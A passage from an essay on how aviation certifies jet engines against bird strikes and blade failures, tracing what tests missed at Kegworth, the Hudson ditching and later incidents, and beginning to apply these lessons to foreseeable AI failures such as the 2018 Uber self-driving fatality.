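The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets its pass criteria for bird-ingestion tests in section 33.76 of the aviation regulations (eCFR, *Bird ingestion*). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets its criteria in paragraph 800 of *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Engines (CS-E)* (2025). The two sets of rules are nearly the same because the authorities and the manufacturers spent years aligning them.

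### The birds

The number and weight of the birds depend on the inlet throat area, the area of the air intake at its narrowest point. The original RB211 fan, 86 inches across, covers about 3.7 square metres, and the throat in front of it would have been a little smaller. The GE90's fan covers more than 7 square metres. The table shows what the American rule would require today for engines of those two sizes.

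| Test | RB211-sized engine | GE90-sized engine | Bird speed | Engine setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large bird | 2.75 kg | 3.65 kg | 200 knots | Full take-off power |
| One large flocking bird | 1.85 or 2.10 kg | 2.50 kg | 200 knots | Fan speed for 90 per cent of take-off thrust |
| Flock of medium birds | One of 1.15 kg and six of 0.70 kg | Four of 1.15 kg | The most damaging speed in normal flight near the ground | Full take-off power |
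| One bird into the core | 1.15 kg | 1.15 kg | 261 knots | Lowest climb power |

Two hundred knots is about 103 metres per second. Another test uses up to sixteen 85-gram birds, but a manufacturer can skip it if the medium birds pass through the fan blades. Manufacturers can use artificial birds if the authority accepts them.

Engineers aim the large bird at the most critical exposed point on the fan blades. Finding that point takes a lot of analysis. EASA expects the manufacturer to consider how strong the casing is, whether several blades might break at once, and whether the shafts and structure could take the imbalance. The large flocking bird must strike a blade at least halfway out. In the flock test, engineers fire the heaviest bird into the core and another at the critical point on the blades, and spread any others evenly across the intake, all within about a second.

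The FAA added the separate core test in 2023, according to the Federal Register. The engine runs at lower power than in the other tests because a slower fan throws less of the bird outwards, so more of it reaches the compressors behind. If a manufacturer can show that no bird material would enter the core during the climb, it runs a test at approach power instead. Under EASA's guidance, that prediction is invalid if the medium-bird test leaves even a single feather in the core, or a smear that glows under ultraviolet light.

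### What counts as a pass

An engine can pass the test with a single large bird even if the bird ruins it, and EASA's guidance accepts a complete loss of thrust. Nobody may touch the power lever for 15 seconds after the strike. The engine must not endanger the aircraft, for example by catching fire, throwing fragments through its casing or becoming impossible to shut down.

An engine must keep working after it strikes a flock of birds. After taking in medium birds, it may lose no more than a quarter of its thrust, and it must then run for 20 minutes at various settings. After taking in a large flocking bird, it must hold at least half of its rated take-off thrust for 14 minutes, then run at lower settings for another six.

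The test schedule for the large flocking bird imitates an emergency return to the airport. According to the test's proposal in the Federal Register (2006), crews learn to fly the aircraft first and leave the throttles alone until they are at least 400 feet up, so the first minute allows no throttle movement. The next 13 minutes give the pilots time to turn back. Then the thrust drops to about a third, rises slightly and falls again, as it would while a pilot kept the aircraft on the correct slope down to the runway.

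The criteria differ because a lone bird can disable only one engine, and an airliner can fly with one engine out. A flock can enter both engines of a twin-engine aircraft at once. If each engine keeps half its thrust, the aircraft has as much thrust as it would with one engine failed and the other at full thrust. The working group behind the proposal counted a "dual-engine power loss" only when the two engines together lost more than the full thrust of one.

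### Where the weights come from

The weights come from records of birds that went into engines in service. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Bird Ingestion* (2000) set the current weights for large single birds and medium flocks, based on strikes from about 90 million flights. Analysts counted a strike only if somebody had found feathers, flesh or body fluids in the engine or its intake. They did not use surveys of how common each species was.

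For each bird weight, the analysts estimated how often birds entered one engine, how often they entered several, and how often an engine then lost at least half its power. They calculated the chance of a twin-engine aircraft losing that much power in both engines by squaring the fraction of strikes that caused such a loss and multiplying the result by the rate of double strikes. For instance, if one strike in ten caused such a loss, one double strike in a hundred would cause it in both engines.

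Squaring treats the engines as independent, which is doubtful. Two engines flying through the same flock have the same forward speed and power setting, so if a strike on one is bad, a strike on the other is more likely than usual to be bad too. The group that worked on large flocking birds a few years later noticed this, rejected such simple formulas, and used a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many imaginary strikes at random and counts the outcomes.

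The data covered more than 325 million departures over thirty years and included about 340 strikes by flocking birds heavier than 1.15 kg, or roughly one per million departures. The target was no more than one catastrophe from such birds per billion flight hours.

The group assumed that 18 per cent of double power losses would end in an accident, so the target of one accident per billion hours allows about 5.6 double power losses in that time. Among engines with throats of 3.5 to 3.9 square metres, the upper end of the RB211's range, large flocking birds entered more than one engine about 74 times per billion hours. On these figures, no more than about one in 13 of those encounters could cause a double power loss if the target is to be met.

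The simulation then drew bird weights, aircraft speeds, fan speeds and points of impact from service records to find a single test that a sufficiently tough engine would pass. For the largest engines, the test used a 2.5 kg bird, the average weight of a snow goose, although the rule is meant to cover flocking birds of up to 3.65 kg. A lighter test bird can stand in for heavier ones because it strikes the outer half of the blade, which the group assumed to be more vulnerable, while many heavier birds would hit closer to the hub.

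The 18 per cent looks like the weakest number in the calculation. Estimates ranged from 5 per cent, in Boeing's data for large engines, to 33 per cent, in the FAA's data for twins. Using 33 per cent would lower the allowance from one encounter in 13 to about one in 24. The group replied, in effect, that twins suffer double strikes much less often than aircraft with three or four engines. That is fair, but it makes the result depend on the mix of aircraft in the world's fleet. The target also depends on airports continuing to control birds as well as they did, and on bird strikes not increasing faster than the group projected over ten years.

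As the proposal stated, no test could directly demonstrate a rate of one catastrophe per billion hours. That would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, by the rule of thumb applied earlier to Hyfil's 17,000 hours.

The authorities have also declined to require tests of the worst case. In 2000 a commenter asked for a large bird of 12 to 15 lb, but the FAA kept the limit at 8 lb. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, later objected that some flocking birds weigh more than 8 lb and that pilots can select full thrust, whereas the new test used 90 per cent. The FAA replied in *Airworthiness Standards; Engine Bird Ingestion* (2007) that designing for the worst combination of all conditions was "beyond the capability of current engine technology".

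Cost was also a factor. In 2000, the FAA estimated that its rule would bring $4.33 million in benefits and $3.91 million in costs for a representative new engine on 120 aircraft. Just over three-quarters of the yearly benefit per aircraft came from cheaper repairs, and only about a tenth from lives saved. Because the benefits exceeded the costs by so little, a test with a much heavier bird would have been difficult to justify by the FAA's method, even if engineers could build an engine to pass it.

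### The standard that Hyfil faced

American bird standards were only a few years old when Rolls-Royce tested the Hyfil fan. The FAA's *Turbine Engine Bird Ingestion Standards*, a chart of successive rules, shows none before 1965. Guidance issued in 1968 seems to have allowed an engine to lose up to a quarter of its thrust after ingesting birds of 1 to 2 lb, and to stop after ingesting a single bird of 3 to 5 lb, provided it shut down safely. The standard moved from guidance into the regulations in 1974.

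The British standard of 1970 is less clear. Countries still had their own requirements, and Rolls-Royce needed approval from both the Air Registration Board and the American regulator. Accounts of the RB211 mention the bird test but don't give the bird weight or pass criterion that applied when the blades shattered, so we can't tell whether the fan failed by losing too much thrust or by becoming dangerous.

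If the British criteria resembled the American ones, the smaller birds may have been as much of a problem as the large one. Under the earlier assumptions for a 4 lb bird, the blades would cut a 2 lb bird into slices of about 12½ ounces, and General Electric's all-carbon blades broke off at about 12 ounces. An engine with a broken fan could still have passed the 4 lb test if the wreckage stayed inside, but after a 2 lb bird it had to keep producing three-quarters of its thrust, which it could hardly do with blades missing.

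### When a blade breaks anyway

A separate rule, section 33.94, covers what happens after a blade comes off. Engineers run the engine at its maximum permitted speed and make its most critical compressor or fan blade fail. The engine then runs for at least 15 seconds, unless the damage stops it sooner, and must contain the debris without catching fire or tearing loose from its mountings (quoted in Turnberg, 2012, *Use of Structural Dynamic Analysis with 33.94 Compliance Policy*).

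The engine does not have to produce any thrust after this. The casing has to contain a heavy object moving at several hundred metres per second, and the structure has to survive the violent shaking of an unbalanced fan. There is a similar test for a turbine blade. The text that RisingUp reprints allows the manufacturer to substitute analysis for whichever of the two tests causes less imbalance.

This test requires the casing to stop a released blade, whether the cause is a bird, a crack, a manufacturing mistake or something nobody has thought of. The rule therefore gives some protection against hazards missing from the list, as long as they end in a lost blade. It gives less protection against several blades breaking at once. Under the bird rule, a manufacturer can substitute a blade-release test for the large-bird test if it can show that losing the blade is more severe.

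### From samples to the whole engine

A manufacturer should have a good idea of what will happen before it fires a bird into a complete engine. It starts by testing small samples of material. For a recent composite blade on the LEAP-1B, the engine of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2025) describe tests of how defects, contamination, the environment, manufacturing variations and damage in service affect the material and the life of the blade. The manufacturer then tests blades and other parts, and finally the engine.

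Manufacturers use analysis to connect these stages. EASA's guidance tells them to find the critical impact parameter, the measure of stress or distortion that best predicts the worst damage. For most modern turbofans, this is the stress in the leading edge of a fan blade. But a blade cuts a heavier slice from a heavier or faster bird, which can move the critical point from the edge to the root, where the reinforced Hyfil blades also had trouble.

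Once engineers know the critical parameter, they can judge whether a test was severe enough even if the bird hit slightly off target. The parameter must stay within 10 per cent of its intended value. A commenter in 2000 called that tolerance excessive. The FAA answered that it applied to the parameter as a whole, and that in practice test crews controlled most individual settings more tightly.

Manufacturers can also use analysis to certify a modified engine without firing another bird, again if the critical parameter stays within 10 per cent of the original's value. They have to validate the method against representative tests and show that it can predict engine test results. EASA does not intend this route for new engines, "considering the present state of the art". The limits of General Electric's panel tests in the 1970s illustrate why.

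### Damage that stays in service

Certification tests use an undamaged engine. In 2007 the National Transportation Safety Board suggested testing fan blades that already had the kind of damage they pick up in service. The FAA declined, saying that the tests left a substantial margin for ordinary strikes and that maintenance instructions limited how much damage an engine could fly with.

Those limits depend on damage tolerance, a part's ability to stay safe while damaged until somebody finds the damage or retires the part. The strength a damaged part still has is called its residual strength. Under the FAA's general guidance on composite structures, AC 20-107B of 2009, a part must keep more residual strength when its damage is harder to find. The guidance mainly concerns airframes, but its reasoning suits blades too.

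Damage too slight for an inspector to notice may remain for the life of the part. The part must therefore still carry its ultimate load, which is usually one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. If a scheduled inspection is expected to find the damage, the part can be weaker until then, but it must still withstand the greatest expected load. After an event that the crew notices immediately, such as a serious bird strike, the part needs only enough strength to complete the flight.

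A crack in metal usually grows slowly, so engineers schedule inspections to catch it before it reaches a dangerous length. A blow to a composite can remove much of its strength at once, with no growth in the damage afterwards, so the inspection interval determines how long an aircraft might fly with a weakened part. Damage to carbon fibre is also harder to find because much of it can be hidden inside.

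### The special conditions for the GE90

When General Electric applied to certify the GE90 in December 1991, the blade-release rule did not suit its carbon-fibre blades. The rule, which is based on how metal blades behave, requires the blade to break at the outermost groove holding it to the hub. The FAA thought a composite blade might be very unlikely to break that low. In such cases it can issue special conditions, which are extra requirements for one design. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1995) for the GE90 set out the requirements and the arguments over them.

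The FAA allowed General Electric to release only the part of the blade in the airflow and leave the root in place, provided it met several conditions. This made the test easier in one respect, because losing a smaller piece can put less load on the engine.

- The root and hub had to hold against twice the greatest outward pull that the engine could produce within its approved limits.
- The company had to set a maximum number of starts and stops for the parts that hold the blade.
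- It had to show that a failure of those parts, from any cause, was "extremely improbable" during the life of the engine.
- A lightning strike on the blade must not create a hazard.

The load and life tests also had to allow for wear, the environment, and variations in materials and manufacture. The outward pull on a blade rises with the square of its speed, so the pull doubles at 141 per cent of normal speed. *GE90 Composite Fan Blade* (2007), a workshop presentation, lists a test at this doubled load among the certification tests, along with tests with birds of 2.5, 5.5 and 8 lb.

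Several commenters objected to this arrangement. Two argued that tests and analysis could not guarantee such a low chance of failure in a complex composite, which might have hidden defects. The FAA conceded that nobody could guarantee it, but held that the test programme made the attachment reliable enough to give equivalent safety. Another commenter wanted General Electric to study a break at the root as well, so that aircraft designers would know what to expect. The FAA refused, because the other conditions were meant to show that such a break was not a probable failure. It also declined to publish a method for calculating the probability, partly because the method might belong to the company.

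In late 1993 General Electric worried that the FAA might single out its composite fan for special bird-strike rules, and asked for consistent tests for all manufacturers. A reader's letter in FlightGlobal pointed out that, a year later, the company was encouraging the FAA to treat it differently.

The critics were right that the FAA had replaced part of a physical test with an argument about probability before there was any service history to check it against. But if General Electric failed to show that the attachment was reliable, it would have to run the standard test with the break at the root.

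The blades have since done well in service. By May 2007 the engines had flown over 8.9 million hours and ingested birds on at least 120 reported occasions, and only three blades had been retired in the first 6 million hours. But even if no attachment had failed in that time, the rule of thumb could only put the failure rate below about one in 3 million hours. EASA has written similar terms for composite fan blades into its general rules and now requires a calculated rate below one in a billion. The service record is far too short to confirm that rate, so the calculation still rests on tests of the attachment and on analysis.

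In the United States, the FAA still uses special conditions. It issued them for the LEAP-1B in 2015 and for the GE9X, a successor to the GE90, in *Special Conditions* (2017). In 2024, eight years after the LEAP-1B was certified, its manufacturer, CFM International, pointed out an error in the conditions for that engine. The FAA corrected them in August 2025.

### Why a few tests are enough

A manufacturer fires perhaps a dozen birds into an engine, and the aviation authority then approves thousands of engines for decades of flying. Three properties of engines make this reasonable, but an AI system may not share all of them.

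The manufacturer tests an engine that represents the type design, and every engine it sells must conform to that design unless the authority approves a change. Engines still differ slightly as they leave the factory, so the authorities require the results to hold for what the FAA's *AC 33.76-1B* (2023) calls the "minimum engine", a new engine with the least favourable thrust, temperatures and speeds that the type design allows. The results must hold for that engine on the hottest day on which it can still reach full thrust.

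Engineers also understand the physics well enough to predict what happens in conditions between those they test. Bird weight, bird speed, point of impact and engine power account for most of the differences between strikes, so engineers can simulate thousands of combinations they will never try on a real engine. These predictions work best for familiar designs. In 2000 the FAA acknowledged that its strike records came mainly from conventional engines, and that the assumptions behind the rule fitted those engines most closely. A new kind of fan obeys the same physics, but the records are a weaker guide to how often it will lose power.

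Finally, engineers can order the conditions from mild to severe, so that passing a severe test also counts as passing the milder ones. They rank strikes by the stress caused in the blade, which they can calculate and measure, because a faster or heavier bird is not always more damaging. A faster bird does more damage to a fixed part, but for the fan blades of most conventional turbofans the worst speed is somewhere between 150 and 220 knots. Above that, the bird hits the blade at a less damaging angle. For small engines, the rule provides for cases in which a lighter bird is the more severe test. To learn as much from as few evaluations, an AI developer would need a comparable measure of how severe each one was.

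## What has aviation certification missed?

Engines that passed every required test have still failed in service because of something the tests left out. Some failed in conditions in which nobody had tested them, and others encountered a bigger hazard than the one in the test. Other failures came from interactions between two systems, or from an engine that no longer matched the one the manufacturer had tested. These four categories can overlap, and the worst accident described here, near Kegworth in England in 1989, fits at least two.

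### Kegworth: a vibration that appeared at altitude

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 flying from Heathrow to Belfast was climbing through 28,300 feet when the outer part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The crew shut down the right engine, which was running normally, and diverted to East Midlands Airport. The damaged engine lost most of its thrust 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, and the aircraft hit the embankment of the M1 motorway. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died and 74 were seriously injured. The official investigation report, *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), explains both the crew's mistake and how the blade got through certification.

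The engine was a CFM56-3C-1, made by CFM International, a joint venture of General Electric and the French firm SNECMA. Earlier versions for the 737 produced 20,000 or 22,000 lb of thrust at take-off, and this one produced 23,500 lb. CFM got the extra thrust largely by changing the control settings, so the new version looked like a small change to an already certified engine.

A fan blade vibrates easily at its natural frequencies, and the air flowing over it can make it vibrate. The manufacturer therefore has to show that vibration will not overstress the blades. CFM attached strain gauges, which measure how far the metal stretches, to some of the blades and ran the engine in a test cell on the ground. The test indicated that the blades would never fail from vibration, because the stresses stayed below half the endurance limit, the level of repeated stress that a metal can take indefinitely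 without cracking.

A test on the ground has to imitate flight in cold air, which changes how a fan behaves. Engineers allow for this with the corrected speed. In metric units, the formula in FAA's *Turbine Engine Vibration Test* (2023) is

*N*c = *N* ÷ √(*T* ÷ 288)

where *N* is the fan's actual speed and *T* is the temperature of the incoming air in kelvin. (288 kelvin is 15 °C, a standard day at sea level.) If the air enters at −18 °C, a plausible figure for an airliner climbing through 28,000 feet, the fan behaves as though it were turning about 6 per cent faster than it is.

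CFM used an adjustable nozzle behind the fan to reach such high corrected speeds on the ground without overloading the core. CFM and the authorities knew that this gave the right corrected speed but not quite the right airflow. They assumed that any dangerous vibration would show up at least faintly on the ground, and that CFM would then run a more realistic test. The method had never failed before. In AI terms, the climb was out-of-distribution for the ground test, even though the corrected speed was the same.

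The assumption was half right. When engineers later went back to the certification data, knowing exactly which vibration to look for, they found traces of it, but the signal was so weak that nobody had noticed it in the background noise.

CFM had also carried test results over from one blade design to the next. It ran strain-gauge tests on its first design up to 103 per cent of the maximum permitted speed. It then modified the blade several times without repeating the test at the top of the range, because its comparisons showed no significant change. The blades braced each other halfway up with shrouds, much like the snubbers on the RB211. One modification, made after a bird test, changed the angle at which the shrouds met from 42 to 25 degrees to help the fan withstand birds. CFM knew this could reduce the damping of blade vibration. Trimble does not say how much the change contributed to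 the failure, but it probably played a part, since CFM later cured the vibration by changing the angle again. That second change could have made the fan weaker against birds, and CFM had to repeat the bird test. Rolls-Royce had faced a similar trade-off with the Hyfil blades.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) accepted the American approval almost automatically. About ten years earlier, the CAA had compared the service records of engines approved under the two countries' rules and found no significant difference, including in how often the engines vibrated unexpectedly. The comparison was reasonable evidence about American certification in general, but it could not show whether this fan was safe at altitude.

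### The search for the cause, and the crew's mistake

CFM at first thought the Kegworth blade was an isolated failure. As the fan broke up, its blades had struck each other and rubbed away the surface where the crack began, so a nick from a stone or a bird was a plausible explanation. On 9 and 11 June 1989, blades broke on two more 737-400s, one operated by Dan-Air and one by British Midland. Both aircraft were climbing at full climb power, at 25,000 and 29,000 feet, and both landed safely. All three blades had broken across nearly the same section.

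Engineers fitted an engine with strain gauges and flew it on a Boeing 707. Between 25,000 and 30,000 feet, the vibration reached about 80 per cent of the endurance limit, whereas a new series of ground tests had produced no more than 50 per cent. Because blades vary, some in ordinary service would have exceeded the limit. The vibration was weak at the climb power of the previous, less powerful version of the engine. Inspections would have helped little, because in the two June failures the crack took only two or three flights to grow until the blade broke.

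Trimble concluded that a similar flight test during certification would have exposed the vibration and kept the engine out of service until CFM had removed it. That seems right, because the 1989 flights showed the problem clearly.

The broken blade alone should not have brought the aircraft down. In certification, CFM had released a complete blade at full power, and the engine shook so badly that it stalled and in effect shut itself down. At Kegworth only the outer part of a blade came off, and after about 20 seconds of shuddering the engine settled and gave close to its normal thrust. The milder failure was more dangerous in one respect, because it left the pilots with a damaged engine that seemed to be working normally. The blade-release test was a severe test of the casing, but it could not show how an engine with a partly broken fan would appear to the pilots. In the Dan-Air incident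 the damage was much worse, the engine ran down by itself, and the crew identified it correctly from the vibration gauge.

The Kegworth crew throttled back the right engine instead of the damaged left one, and the automatic throttle made their mistake more convincing. It had kept the left engine's setting too high for the damaged engine to sustain, so the engine kept stalling. When the pilots disconnected the automatic throttle to throttle back the right engine, it happened to have reduced the left engine's setting enough for that engine to recover. The shuddering therefore stopped just as they closed the wrong throttle. The left engine's vibration gauge was at its maximum, but it was small, and pilots had learned to distrust such gauges on older aircraft. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-400*, an account of the accident's lessons, the airline had given its pilots a one-day course on the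 new instruments but had no simulator equipped with them. An engine certification test involves no pilots, so it would not have revealed any of these problems.

The CAA withdrew its approval of the engine after the June failures. In 1989 the FAA limited the power pilots could use, and in 1990 it required dampers on the blades. In December 1996 it required redesigned blades on the affected engines, which ended the power limits (FAA, 1996).

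The effect on certification is harder to trace. Trimble recommended compulsory flight tests with instrumented engines. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Continued Rotation and Rotor Locking Tests* (1996) instead required vibration surveys to cover the corrected speeds found throughout the range of flight. The agency presented this as a way to align American and European rules. In its proposal for the rule, *Airworthiness Standards; Windmilling and Rotor Locking Tests, and Vibration and Vibration Tests* (1995), it said that the industry already worked this way. That is hard to reconcile with Trimble's description of how American manufacturers tested, though they may have changed their practice after the accident. Under the 2023 guidance, a manufacturer may study the effects of altitude in flight or in a test chamber that reproduces them.

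### The Hudson: heavier birds and a slower fan

On 15 January 2009 US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of Canada geese at 2,818 feet, about a minute and a half after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), each engine took in at least two geese weighing about 8 lb apiece. Neither engine could keep the aircraft in the air, and the crew landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

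The engines were another CFM model, certified in 1993. *US Airways Flight 1549 Ditching on the Hudson River*, an NTSB presentation by Reichel, compares the accident with the certification tests. In one test, the engine had to shut down safely after a 4 lb bird hit the fan. In another, a 2½ lb bird went into the core. The geese were far heavier than either bird, yet the fan blades were dented but intact. The serious damage was in the cores, where the geese wrecked the adjustable vanes that guide air into the high-pressure compressor.

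The NTSB found that the size and number of the birds well exceeded the certification standard. The standard test was also run at full take-off power, which was demanding for the fan blades but fairly gentle on the core, because a slower fan lets more of a bird into the core. According to the FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023), Flight 1549's fans were turning at about 82 per cent of full speed. The outward acceleration of a bird on the blades depends on the square of that speed, so it was about a third weaker than at 100 per cent. The aircraft was also flying faster than it would at take-off, which gave each bird less time on the blades to move outwards.

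The hazard had also been growing while the test stayed the same. According to the NTSB's accident report, North America had about 1.2 million Canada geese in 1970 and 5.5 million in 2008. Most of the increase was in geese that live in one place all year, though the birds that hit Flight 1549 were migrants. Populations were growing for 13 of the 14 North American bird species that weigh over 8 lb. The FAA had already responded to the danger from heavy flocking birds with its 2007 rule, but it applied only to new engine designs with large intakes and did not require firing such a bird into the core.

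In 2010 the NTSB asked the FAA to have engines tested with medium birds at the lowest fan speed expected in a climb, and to consider testing engine cores with large flocking birds. In March 2013 the FAA asked an advisory committee to review the core ingestion standards. The committee accepted its working group's report in 2015, the FAA proposed a rule in July 2018, and the final rule took effect on 5 June 2023. That was more than fourteen years after the accident, although the NTSB had described the purpose of the test within about sixteen months of it.

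Part of the delay came from real technical questions. For instance, the FAA first proposed letting manufacturers combine the new test with the old one if the fan speeds differed by no more than 1 per cent. It raised the limit to 3 per cent after manufacturers objected that fan speed often changes by 3 to 5 per cent between take-off and climb, even if the pilot doesn't move the throttle. The economic case was also fairly close. Using a 7 per cent discount rate, the FAA estimated benefits of $73.7 million over 27 years and costs of $64 million. Still, these two points don't seem enough to explain a fourteen-year delay.

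The new test addresses fan speed much better than bird size. Its bird weighs at most 1.15 kg and strikes with about 10 kilojoules of energy. The FAA argued correctly that this is of the same order as the energy in its large flocking bird test. But an 8 lb (3.6 kg) goose hitting an aircraft at the speed the FAA gives for Flight 1549 has about 28 kilojoules, and each of that flight's engines took in at least two geese. An engine that passes the new test could still fail in the same encounter. The rule also applies only when a manufacturer seeks certification, so it did not require changes to the thousands of similar engines already flying.

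### The LEAP-1B: a safety device that let in smoke

The LEAP-1B, the CFM engine on the Boeing 737 MAX, contains a load reduction device. If a bird strike or a lost blade throws the fan badly out of balance, the device lets part of the fan's support give way, so less vibration reaches the rest of the engine and the aircraft.

In 2023 the device operated after bird strikes on two Southwest Airlines flights, one from Havana in March and one from New Orleans in December. It worked as intended both times, but the engine's oil system was damaged in the process and oil leaked into the hot compressed air inside the engine. Airliners use some of that air to ventilate the cabin and cockpit. On the Havana flight, smoke from the right engine filled the passenger cabin. On the New Orleans flight, smoke came from the left engine, which supplies air to the cockpit, and the captain had trouble seeing the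 instruments. Both aircraft landed safely.

The engine and its safety device had each worked roughly as intended. The problem arose from the engine's connection to the ventilation system, a connection that a test stand does not have. Engineers can check on the ground that a damaged engine sheds no dangerous debris and shuts down, but nobody has to breathe the engine's air during the test. American rules list toxic air from the engine as a hazard, but manufacturers address it mainly through a safety analysis, which can cover only the chains of events that somebody thinks to include.

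In June 2025 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a modification to the engines when it was ready, and make sure pilots knew about the danger in the meantime. CFM and Boeing were developing software to shut off the air from a damaged engine automatically. Until aircraft had it, pilots would have to recognise the problem and shut off the air themselves, possibly in a cockpit full of smoke. The NTSB also asked the authorities to find out whether two related engines, the LEAP-1A and LEAP-1C, had the same weakness.

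### Blades that did not match the test

Two failures on later RB211 engines came from differences between an engine in service and the one that had passed the tests.

In October 1999 a Boeing 767 hit a wood pigeon just after taking off from Gatwick, and one of its fan blades lost its outer third. In its bulletin *Boeing 767-336, G-BNWM* (2000), Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch called this inconsistent with the engine's certification test. An engine of the same type had taken in eight 1½ lb birds at take-off power during that test, and had come out in such good condition that Rolls-Royce apparently used it for further tests. A wood pigeon weighs at most 1.65 lb, little more than one of the test birds. The broken blade had no earlier crack or flaw in its metal.

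The investigators suspected the lining around the fan, a soft material that blade tips can rub against without harm. An approved workshop had repaired one segment by an approved method. After the bird strike, that segment came away whole, slid over its neighbour and formed a ramp that the blade tips ran into. The AAIB described this only as a possible mechanism, but it fits the curled tips of the blades. Rolls-Royce began to study how strong the linings were after repair, which a bird test on a new engine would not reveal.

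The other failure began in the factory. On 1 March 2002 a fan blade broke near its root on a Boeing 747 flying from Sydney to Bangkok with 290 people on board. It was one of Rolls-Royce's hollow titanium blades, made by bonding plates together. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the crack to a spot about 12 millimetres across where the plates had not joined. Rolls-Royce had seen the flaw on an X-ray in 1991. The company accepted some small defects in that area because perfect bonding was hard to achieve there, and the blade met its criteria. After the failure, Rolls-Royce calculated that the largest safe defect in such a critical place was 6 millimetres. The blade had completed 9,444 of its permitted 15,000 flights.

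The in-service inspections were not designed to find a defect in that part of the blade. One of them, done every 200 flights, checked whether the hollow inside had lost its vacuum, which would indicate a crack through the wall. Marks on the fracture suggested that the crack had reached the outer surface only about 40 flights before the blade broke. Even if the check could detect such a crack, it would have had only about a one in five chance of falling within those 40 flights.

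In this case, maintenance staff had done the check ten days before the failure. Rolls-Royce had a record of it, but investigators could not find the result. The engine had averaged about one and a half flights a day, so the crack was probably already open at the surface at the time of the check. But it may not yet have connected with the hollow, in which case the check would have missed it.

The casing stopped the broken blade, as the blade-release test requires, but the other blades then broke up. Pieces of them escaped through the cowling and in front of it, and punctured the wing and the fuselage. The neighbouring engine ingested some of the debris but kept running, and nobody was hurt.

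### How aviation learns from failures

After the Sydney failure, Rolls-Royce could search its manufacturing records for other blades with similar defects. Within eleven days it told airlines to remove 109 of them. It later added 77 more and 112 similar blades from another version of the engine. By December it had confirmed that all of them were out of service.

Aviation makes up for much of what its tests miss by investigating problems that arise in service. Crews and mechanics report what goes wrong, and investigators look for a cause that other aircraft might share. The manufacturer then issues instructions for a repair, an inspection or a limit on use. If the danger is serious enough, the aviation authority makes them compulsory with an airworthiness directive, and an aircraft may not fly unless its operator complies. Because engines of one type share a design and have detailed records,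 what investigators learn from one can be applied to all the others.

The system relies on failures that people survive. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, and a strong casing can keep a broken blade from harming anyone, so after most engine failures the aircraft lands and investigators can examine the damaged engine. According to the NTSB, bird strikes damaged one engine on 3,239 turbine-powered civil aircraft in the United States between 1990 and 2008, and two engines on 108. The single-engine cases provided plenty of evidence at comparatively little risk, but they were a weaker guide to what would happen when a flock disabled both engines at once.

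It also relies on people to report the strikes they see. In 2005 the US Department of Agriculture compared the FAA's database with the records of three airports and three airlines, and found that the database held only 21 per cent of known wildlife strikes. The NTSB asked for compulsory reporting in 1999 and again in 2009. The FAA declined, citing research that found the share of strikes reported had risen to 39 per cent while damaging strikes had not increased. Voluntary reporting may be good enough for spotting serious damage, which is hard to overlook, but it makes the true rate of strikes less certain, and the engine standards depend partly on such rates.

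Regulators can also act too slowly on a timely warning. In August 2016 a fan blade broke on a Southwest Airlines 737, and the aircraft landed safely. A year later the FAA proposed inspections of similar blades, but it had not made them compulsory by April 2018, when a blade broke on another Southwest 737 and debris from the engine killed a passenger. The authorities then ordered inspections every 3,000 flights. AIN's *Regulators Mandate More Inspections for 737NG Fan Blades* (2018) reports that they cut the interval to 1,600 that autumn. By then, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the manufacturer had learned more from cracks found in the first inspections.

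Forty-seven people died at Kegworth before anyone knew that the blades could vibrate dangerously, and the evidence from that one engine was not enough to identify the fault. Similar aircraft kept flying for five months while investigators considered bird damage and other explanations. The two June failures, which hurt nobody, gave the engineers the pattern they needed. If either had happened before the January flight, CFM might have found the fault without a fatal accident, but neither the company nor the authorities could control the order of the failures.

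## Which AI failures came from hazards that could have been foreseen and tested?

The engineers who re-examined CFM's certification data after Kegworth already knew which vibration to look for. Anyone who studies an AI accident has the same advantage over the people who built the system. People who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) by giving people accounts of obscure historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who knew the outcome rated it as more likely than those who did not, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

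A hazard is foreseeable if a competent developer could identify it before release from records, experience or analysis. To avoid hindsight, the evidence must date from before the accident, such as the developer's own test list or training material, a regulator's guidance, or a report of an earlier incident. An investigator's later remark that the danger was obvious does not count.

Whether a hazard counts as foreseeable also depends on how specifically it is described, since nobody could have predicted an accident in full detail but anyone could have predicted that a car might hit someone. A sensible description is specific enough for an engineer to write a test, such as "a person crosses the road away from a crosswalk".

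By this standard, somebody had named the hazard beforehand in each of the first five cases below, though only in general terms in two of them. The cases differ more in what the developer had tested and in who was or could have been hurt.

### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, but her phone was streaming a television show and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the employee's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor assessment of risks as a contributing factor.

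The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software's classification of an object helped determine the path it predicted for that object. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated a person walking across the road as a series of new objects that were standing still or travelling along a lane. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

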